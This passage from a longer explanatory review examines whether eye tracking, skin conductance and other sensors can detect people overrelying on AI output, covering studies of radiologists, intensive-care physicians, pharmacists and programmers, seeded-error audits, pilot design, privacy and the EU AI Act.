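The researchers also compared the signals with the quality of the code. Early in the tasks they did alone, people with a higher overall level of skin conductance tended to write better code, and those with larger individual skin responses tended to write worse code. Neither relationship appeared when they used ChatGPT. Halfway through, more blinking went with better code when people worked alone and with worse code when they used ChatGPT. Burelli and colleagues conclude that researchers should revalidate skin conductance measures of effort before using them on people who work with AI. Some of these results may be due to chance, because there were so many combinations of signal, period and condition. Still, a detector trained on people working alone could give misleading readings once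 they have an assistant.

The study did not measure whether students accepted wrong code, but its data might make this possible. No student's program ran successfully against the researchers' tests, so there are plenty of errors to examine. The researchers have published the students' exchanges with ChatGPT, their keystrokes, and their final code with marks for each part. Someone could trace which errors came from ChatGPT, label the moments when students accepted them, and test whether the EEG or blinks differed at those moments.

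### Skin conductance, heart rate and trust

Researchers who use skin conductance and heart measurements to study trust usually reason that people are calmer with a machine they trust. Akash and colleagues' classifier combined skin conductance with EEG, so its accuracy doesn't show what skin conductance contributed. Studies that report the signals separately disagree:

| Situation | Skin conductance | Heart |
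|---|---|---|
| Playing Tetris in a self-driving car | Higher with more trust | – |
| Text chat, when mental load was low | Lower with more trust | – |
| Working with a robot (*PPTP*) | Predicted stated trust, but trust rose with mental load | – |
| Reading health information (Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025)) | No significant correlation with trust | No significant correlation with trust |

Of these experiments, only the health one asked people to judge written answers like those an AI assistant gives. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues had 40 people read 12 answers to health questions and rate their trust in each. Health professionals had written half the answers and a large language model the other half. The researchers labelled the answers as human or AI regardless of who had written them. People trusted the language model's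 answers more (3.85 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), but they trusted answers less when they were labelled as AI (3.67 against 3.80).

Heart rate variability (p = 0.025) and skin temperature (p = 0.029) also appeared to be higher for answers labelled as AI. Skin temperature appeared to be higher for answers that the language model had written, too (p = 0.022). Skin conductance did not differ significantly.

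These differences may be due to chance. The researchers tested six bodily measures for three effects each, which makes 18 tests, and about one of them should fall below 0.05 by luck. They did not correct for this, reasoning that most of the measures were unrelated to one another, but unrelated measures also produce false positives. Multiplying the smallest p-value by 18 to correct for the number of tests gives about 0.40.

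#### Predicting trust in new people

The researchers then trained models to predict whether a person's trust in an answer was high or low, and tested each model on people left out of the training data. A guess should be right roughly half the time, because they divided the ratings at the median. The best model used only eye movements and was right 73% of the time, compared with 72% for the best model that also used heart, skin conductance and temperature data.

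The bodily signals looked more useful when the models predicted the exact trust score. The best model explained 25% of the variance with eye movements, 19% with bodily signals and 35% with both. With bodily signals alone, the other kinds of model explained only 1% to 8%. The researchers tried five kinds of model for predicting the score and ten for classifying trust as high or low, and the best of several results usually overstates performance somewhat.

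Even the eye-tracking result is probably too high. The researchers recorded gaze on three parts of the screen, including the scale on which people rated their trust. People who trusted an answer less made more eye movements there. If the models included those movements, as they seem to have done, they predicted the trust ratings partly from how people moved their eyes while giving them.

Participants did not have to act on the health information, so the experiment can't show whether the signals would pick out someone about to follow bad medical advice.

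### What a person is aroused about

The health study also shows that researchers can interpret the same reading in opposite ways. In their results, Sun, Ma and colleagues say that higher skin temperature suggests more arousal or stress in response to AI content. In their discussion, they say it suggests less arousal and stress, which fits the higher trust in the language model's answers. Stress often cools the fingers by narrowing their blood vessels, which would favour the second interpretation. But Burelli and colleagues cite a study in which professional programmers wore wristbands through a normal working day, and their skin temperature rose with the mental load they reported.

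Even when researchers agree that someone is aroused, skin conductance doesn't show why, because the same nerves drive sweating whatever the cause. For example, a police analyst might read in a Copilot answer that two teams have met before. Her skin conductance might rise because she doubts the claim. It might also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the match took place, such as that the match would help to justify a ban or that her briefing is due in ten minutes.

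The timing of a physiological response can narrow down its cause a little. A skin response begins one to three seconds after its trigger, so the trigger falls within a two-second window. At a typical speed of about four words a second, a person reads about eight words in that window, which narrows the trigger to part of a sentence if an eye tracker records where the person was reading. Heart rate variability needs about a minute of recording, in which a person reads about 240 words, more than many of an assistant's answers contain.

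Locating the sentence would still leave the analyst's three reasons open, since all of them could apply to the same words.

Burelli and colleagues made no prediction about how often programmers would show skin responses while using ChatGPT, because programmers might be calmer overall but react sharply each time they found an error in its code. A high count could therefore come from a programmer who caught many errors, while one who pasted the same code without reading it might show hardly any response.

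## Checking the people who review AI output

Many organisations that use AI rely on a qualified person to review its output before anyone acts on it. The best evidence on how well these reviewers perform comes from medicine, where researchers can show doctors wrong suggestions about cases with known answers.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

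| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reports. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. For example, if they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

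*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% clean without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% clean both times. Experience protected them better than it protected the mammogram readers, but each experience group apparently had only three readers.

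Dratsch and colleagues recorded no physiological signals, but they planned to use eye tracking next, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). Their experiment would have suited eye tracking well because it produced many mistakes. Radiologists misread an average of 6.5 to 9.6 of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms, depending on experience, so the group made roughly 180 to 260 such mistakes. The fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues produced only about 39 wrong decisions for training its models.

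### Missed cancers and slightly fewer looks

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and six weeks later assessed the same ones with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

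Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found about ten without AI and five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Their fixation rate changed much less, from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it (p = 0.03). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing. Over 25 seconds, the difference is less than one fixation, which ordinary variation between readers and images would probably hide.

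When the AI raised a false alarm, readers' fixations were slightly shorter than without AI (0.54 seconds against 0.56), but they correctly cleared more of the healthy women (39% against 21%). Readers therefore looked less with AI in both situations, but their decisions were worse when it missed a cancer and better when it raised a false alarm. Everyone read the mammograms without AI first, so some of these changes may come from seeing the cases a second time.

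According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues also report that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. The researchers measured this change against the same person's earlier reading of the same image without AI. A hospital would not have that earlier reading, so it couldn't use the change to detect overreliance. If it did have one, it could compare the two diagnoses instead.

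Reviewers can also do better work while looking less at parts of an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. An alarm triggered by less time on the rest of the breast would have flagged these radiologists even though their accuracy had improved.

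### Dangerous advice in intensive care

A more direct test compares each doctor's eye movements with how far they follow the AI. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 19 intensive-care physicians to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse.

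For each patient, the physician examined the evidence and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed recommended doses and four explanations for them, and the physician could change the prescription. The researchers had invented the six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were dangerous because the doses were far too high or too low. Because physicians prescribed before seeing the advice, the researchers could calculate how far each one moved toward it, a measure called weight of advice.

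Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was dangerous and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received 94 fixations with dangerous advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a clear difference. The explanations could hardly have exposed the error, since the researchers showed the same ones with both versions of a case.

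Neither fixations nor blinks showed a clear relation to weight of advice for either drug, whether the recommendations were safe or dangerous.

The higher average for dangerous advice doesn't show which physicians are at risk. One physician may study a dangerous dose and reject it, while another studies it just as long and adopts it. A detector would work only if their gaze differed in some other way.

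The extra attention to dangerous doses may also depend on how obvious the mistakes were. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to get a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice. A slightly excessive dose might attract no more attention than a correct one, and more physicians might follow it.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful relation. Nineteen physicians each received two dangerous recommendations, which gave 38 decisions. Even if these were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.32 to reach statistical significance, so one that explained a tenth of the variation could easily have gone undetected. With only 19 independent decisions, the threshold would be about 0.46. The true threshold lies between the two, because each physician's two decisions are related.

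The physicians blinked about six times a minute while reading the paper chart and 20 times a minute while looking at the AI screen. Researchers often take frequent blinking as a sign of low concentration, but a detector based on that assumption might mostly detect whether someone was reading small print.

### Pharmacists checking pills

Before handing over medicine, a pharmacist compares the pills in the bottle with a picture of the correct pills, so the evidence is easy to locate. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), Tsai, Kim and colleagues used webcams to track the eyes of 30 pharmacists as they each checked 200 bottles on screen. For half of the bottles, an AI helped by showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. For 15 of the pharmacists, it also showed a chart of its certainty.

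The AI changed where pharmacists looked first. Without it, they looked first at the reference picture 74% of the time and at the filled bottle otherwise. With the simpler version of the AI, they looked first at its verdict 42% of the time, but they still looked at the pills about as often as they did without the AI.

Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists looked at the pills for a median of 1.30 seconds when the AI was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. The pharmacists also looked longer at the reference picture when the AI was wrong (0.54 seconds against 0.41). The researchers did not test whether pharmacists who looked longer were more likely to catch the mistakes.

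Some of the extra time may have been spent because the pills were harder to identify. The wrong verdicts were apparently mistakes the AI had actually made, though the researchers included them more often than they would normally occur. An AI may fail on worn or badly photographed pills that people also find difficult. The pharmacists checked different medicines when they worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how long they would have looked at the same pills without it.

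Tsai and colleagues, summarising a companion paper, report that pharmacists who saw a chart of the AI's certainty generally made faster decisions and were protected against bad advice to approve a wrongly filled bottle. The other group became slower, and its accuracy fell when the advice was bad. A rule that treated quick decisions as careless would therefore have flagged the group that was better protected. That group also looked at the pills for longer (0.92 seconds against 0.80), so gaze time would have been a better guide than speed. This is encouraging for gaze, but a difference between two groups of 15 can't show which pharmacist is about to make a mistake.

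### Developers reviewing AI-written code

Eye-tracking studies of AI-written code have mostly described how people divide their attention. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 developers check and fix code generated by Copilot and told only half of them where it came from. Those who were told did better and had a higher workload. *An Eye for AI* (2026) recorded the gaze of 35 professional and student developers alongside a log of the AI's suggestions and their edits. *Beyond the Prompt* found that AI help changed which parts of the code novices looked at and how often.

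To study overreliance, researchers could plant bugs in the suggestions and use recordings like these to compare how developers looked at the bugs they accepted and the ones they caught. Looking only at the faulty line would not be enough, because the line often seems correct until the developer reads another function that depends on it.

### Five ways to check a reviewer

An employer who wants to know whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes has cheaper options than a sensor.

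| Check | What it can detect | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on source evidence | Accepting an answer without looking at the evidence | A tracker for each reviewer, and a list of the evidence each decision needs | People who look without taking in what they see |
| Pupils, skin, heart or brain | Changes in effort or arousal, and perhaps doubts nobody voiced | Equipment, calibration and discomfort | Errors that raise no doubt |
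| Response times and clicks | Very quick approvals and sources nobody opened | Almost nothing | Slow mistakes; it also flags fast experts |
| Override rate | A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the AI | Almost nothing | Whether the overrides were right |
| Seeded errors | Whether the reviewer accepts a known mistake | Staff time to write, track and remove the errors | Kinds of mistake that nobody planted |

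Fast responses are hard to interpret as a sign of overreliance because the AI is partly meant to save time. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports that radiologists read mammograms 38% faster with AI and that their sensitivity fell by 7%. But the pharmacists who saw the AI's certainty were both faster and better protected against overreliance.

The order in which reviewers do things may be more informative than how fast they do them. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) let dentists switch AI markings on and off while looking for tooth decay on X-rays. The dentists typically switched the markings on a little under halfway through and kept them on for about a quarter of the time. From the software's log alone, a researcher can tell that the dentists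 looked at the X-ray first, but not whether they had reached an opinion before they saw the markings.

**Override rates.** Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with an AI and testing how well they work without it, but notes that researchers still have to validate both measures. Override rates are especially hard to interpret when the AI is accurate. The pharmacists' AI is normally right 98.46% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would override about 15 of every 1,000 verdicts. A reviewer who accepted every wrong verdict and overrode 15 right ones would have the same rate.

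**Seeded errors.** Planting errors in AI output is the only one of the five checks that measures overreliance directly. It can also reveal weaknesses that don't appear in training records. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The training was not enough to prevent this, though it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

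A few seeded errors give only a rough estimate of how often one reviewer accepts errors. If a reviewer accepts three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 11% to 60%. With 30 out of 100, it narrows to between 22% and 40%. If one output in 50 contains a seeded error, a reviewer would have to check 5,000 outputs to see 100 seeded errors. An employer could get a reliable estimate for a whole team much sooner.

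Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful, because they see more mistakes than usual. One planted error in 50 adds two percentage points to the error rate, which would more than double the number of mistakes the pharmacists' AI normally makes. The students in the space-capsule experiment became more careful after seeing their aid fail early. An audit might therefore reduce overreliance while it runs and underestimate how much there was before.

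Auditors must keep planted errors from leaving the organization. They could hold back every output that contains one until the reviewer has decided, then show the reviewer the mistake and correct the record. They should also plant omissions, because the readers in Taib and colleagues' study did worst when the AI failed to mark something.

Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on that experiment, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. These tests would reveal a rise in the AI's error rate after a software update, but not which readers would miss the extra errors.

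### Running a pilot

Before buying sensors for everyone, an employer could test them on a group of volunteers. If 60 reviewers each checked AI output with 40 errors planted in it, the pilot would produce 2,400 chances to overrely. If they accepted 30% of the errors, researchers would have 720 cases of overreliance to study.

1. Prepare a right and a wrong version of each output, and decide at random which one each reviewer sees. This keeps the errors from all falling on the hardest items. Count overreliance when the reviewer's answer matches the AI's mistake, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did with trainee radiologists, and record other wrong answers separately.

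2. Record response times, clicks and opened sources as well as the sensor data. End each recording before the reviewer starts to respond. Give some reviewers the same items without AI to find out how often people make those mistakes unaided.

3. Train the detector on some reviewers and test it on others. Keep a final group out of the process until every choice about the model is fixed.

4. Test whether the detector can separate wrong outputs that people accepted from right outputs that they accepted. The software already knows when someone clicks "approve", so a sensor that only predicts approval is of little use at that point.

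5. Compare a model that uses logs and past seeded errors with one that also uses the sensor, at the same number of alarms. Decide in advance how many extra errors the sensor must catch to justify its cost.

6. Set the alarm threshold for the error rate in normal work, which will be much lower than in the pilot.

The last step can reverse the result. Tsai and colleagues lowered their AI's accuracy from 98.46% to 79% to get enough mistakes to study. Suppose reviewers accept all the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones, and a detector catches half of the accepted errors while raising false alarms on 10% of the accepted right verdicts. For every 1,000 verdicts, the results would be:

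| | In the experiment | In normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 210 | 15 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 84 | 6 |
| Correct alarms | 42 | 3 |
| False alarms | 79 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 35% | 3% |

Whether 3% is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. If each alarm leads to a second check, the alarms pay for themselves when:

Share of alarms that are correct > cost of a second check ÷ (cost of a missed error × chance that the second check finds it)

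Suppose a second check takes two minutes, a missed error wastes an hour and the second reviewer finds four errors in five. Second checks then save time overall only if more than 2 ÷ (60 × 0.8), or about 4.2%, of the checked verdicts are wrong. The detector would therefore be worth using at the experiment's error rate but not in normal use. However, a missed error in a pharmacy can give a patient the wrong drug, which may do far more harm than an hour of wasted work. The detector would then be worth having, since only about 0.6% of accepted verdicts chosen at random for a second check would be wrong.

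### Assistants that respond to the user's body

A sensor might prevent overreliance by prompting the reviewer instead of calling in a colleague. Researchers have built assistants that respond to gaze or skin conductance, but they built them to detect when someone is struggling and offer more help from the AI.

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while a system measured their skin conductance and mouse movements. When the system's estimate of a person's mental load passed a threshold, it offered an explanation from a language model. It adjusted the threshold after each question, for example becoming quicker to offer help after someone had answered wrongly without it. They compared this system with one that adjusted the threshold in the opposite direction and one that adjusted it at random.

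| Version | Answers that were right | Average offers of help accepted, out of 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the user | 62% | 9.8 |
| Adjusted at random | 55% | 6.8 |
| Adjusted the wrong way | 51% | 6.0 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better timing, but extra help may also explain it, because people accepted about three more explanations with the first version than with the random one. In 61% of cases, the detector's output matched people's own statements about whether they needed help. The system also used information that a workplace assistant would lack, namely how hard each question was and whether the person had answered it correctly.

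The experiment did not measure whether people accepted wrong explanations. A system that makes people more willing to accept help could increase overreliance if the help is sometimes wrong. One participant said they relaxed in one part of the session "because I knew the AI would help me anyway".

*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that receives smart-glasses video with a dot marking where the wearer is looking. Thirty-six people read short texts and then talked to the assistant about them. They recalled 96.3% of the tested facts after using it, compared with 88.9% after using an assistant that was given only the text (p = 0.019). Measures of deeper understanding did not differ significantly.

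The assistant sometimes misinterpreted participants' eye movements. Several participants had reread a passage to confirm it or connect two ideas, but the assistant interpreted this as confusion. One said it had flagged the parts they understood best. A system designed to detect overreliance could instead mistake rereading for careful checking.

Danry and colleagues originally wanted the assistant to step in while people were reading. In early trials, the interruptions often came at bad moments and frustrated people, even when the assistant correctly identified what they found difficult. The researchers therefore made it wait until people finished reading. A warning about an AI's mistake could also wait until the end of a document, as long as it appeared before the reviewer approved the document.

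*GazeCopilot* (2025) feeds live gaze data into a coding assistant's prompts so the assistant can adapt its help to what the developer seems to understand. Like the other two systems, it looks for signs of difficulty. Someone who smoothly reads a false but plausible sentence shows no difficulty, so nothing would prompt any of the three systems to interrupt.

No result from these systems shows that prompts based on gaze or physiology make people accept fewer wrong outputs. To test this, researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' design. One group of reviewers would get prompts triggered by the sensor, another would get the same number at random moments, and a third would get none. All three would review outputs containing the same seeded errors. If random prompts worked as well as sensor-triggered ones, the benefit would come from reminding people to check, and a timer could replace the sensor.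 The researchers would also have to count the correct outputs that reviewers rejected, because a prompt that made reviewers suspicious of everything would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### Recordings, incentives and consent

Sensors lose more data from some people than from others. Nagendran and colleagues excluded some physicians because the glasses could not reliably detect their pupils. Tsai and colleagues analyzed data for 5,205 of the 6,000 bottles that their pharmacists checked. They had also excluded people who needed bifocals or had glaucoma or uncorrected cataracts, and Danry and colleagues excluded people who could not swap their glasses for contact lenses. An employer could not exclude such people so easily. If the system ignored missing recordings, some reviewers, many of them older, would work without the safeguard. If it treated missing recordings as alarms,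 they would face constant second checks.

Reviewers will also adapt to whatever the employer measures. If a performance review counts how often they look at the source, they can learn to rest their eyes on it long enough to be counted. The space-capsule experiments showed that people can open all the evidence without taking it in, even when nobody rewards them for opening it. Counting looks could therefore slow the work and make the gaze record less informative. Seeded errors are harder to catch without reading, but reviewers may learn to recognise them or warn one another, so auditors need to keep varying them.

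Volunteers in an experiment can refuse a sensor with little consequence, as happened in Russell and colleagues' study of Copilot in Word. Employees may not feel free to refuse when a manager asks. Eye-tracking glasses also film colleagues and patients, which Nagendran and colleagues identify as a privacy problem in real hospitals.

A recording made to help a reviewer might later be used against them. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. In such a case, a gaze record could show that a doctor never looked at the relevant scan, or seem to clear a doctor who looked at it without taking it in. Before a pilot starts, an employer would need to settle who can see the recordings, how long to keep them and whether managers may use them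 in disciplinary cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to measure how often those people accept wrong output, and the trial with trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so employers may need to check which date is in force.

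Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a heartbeat. The Act's introductory text counts surprise and excitement as emotions but excludes physical states such as fatigue. A system that only records whether a reviewer looked at a source does not obviously infer an emotion. One that interprets an EEG response as surprise at the AI's mistake, or a skin response as anxiety about it, comes much closer to what the Act bans. An employer who wanted to use such a system would probably have to show that the safety exception applied, which would be easier if the reviewers checked cancer scans than if they checked marketing copy.
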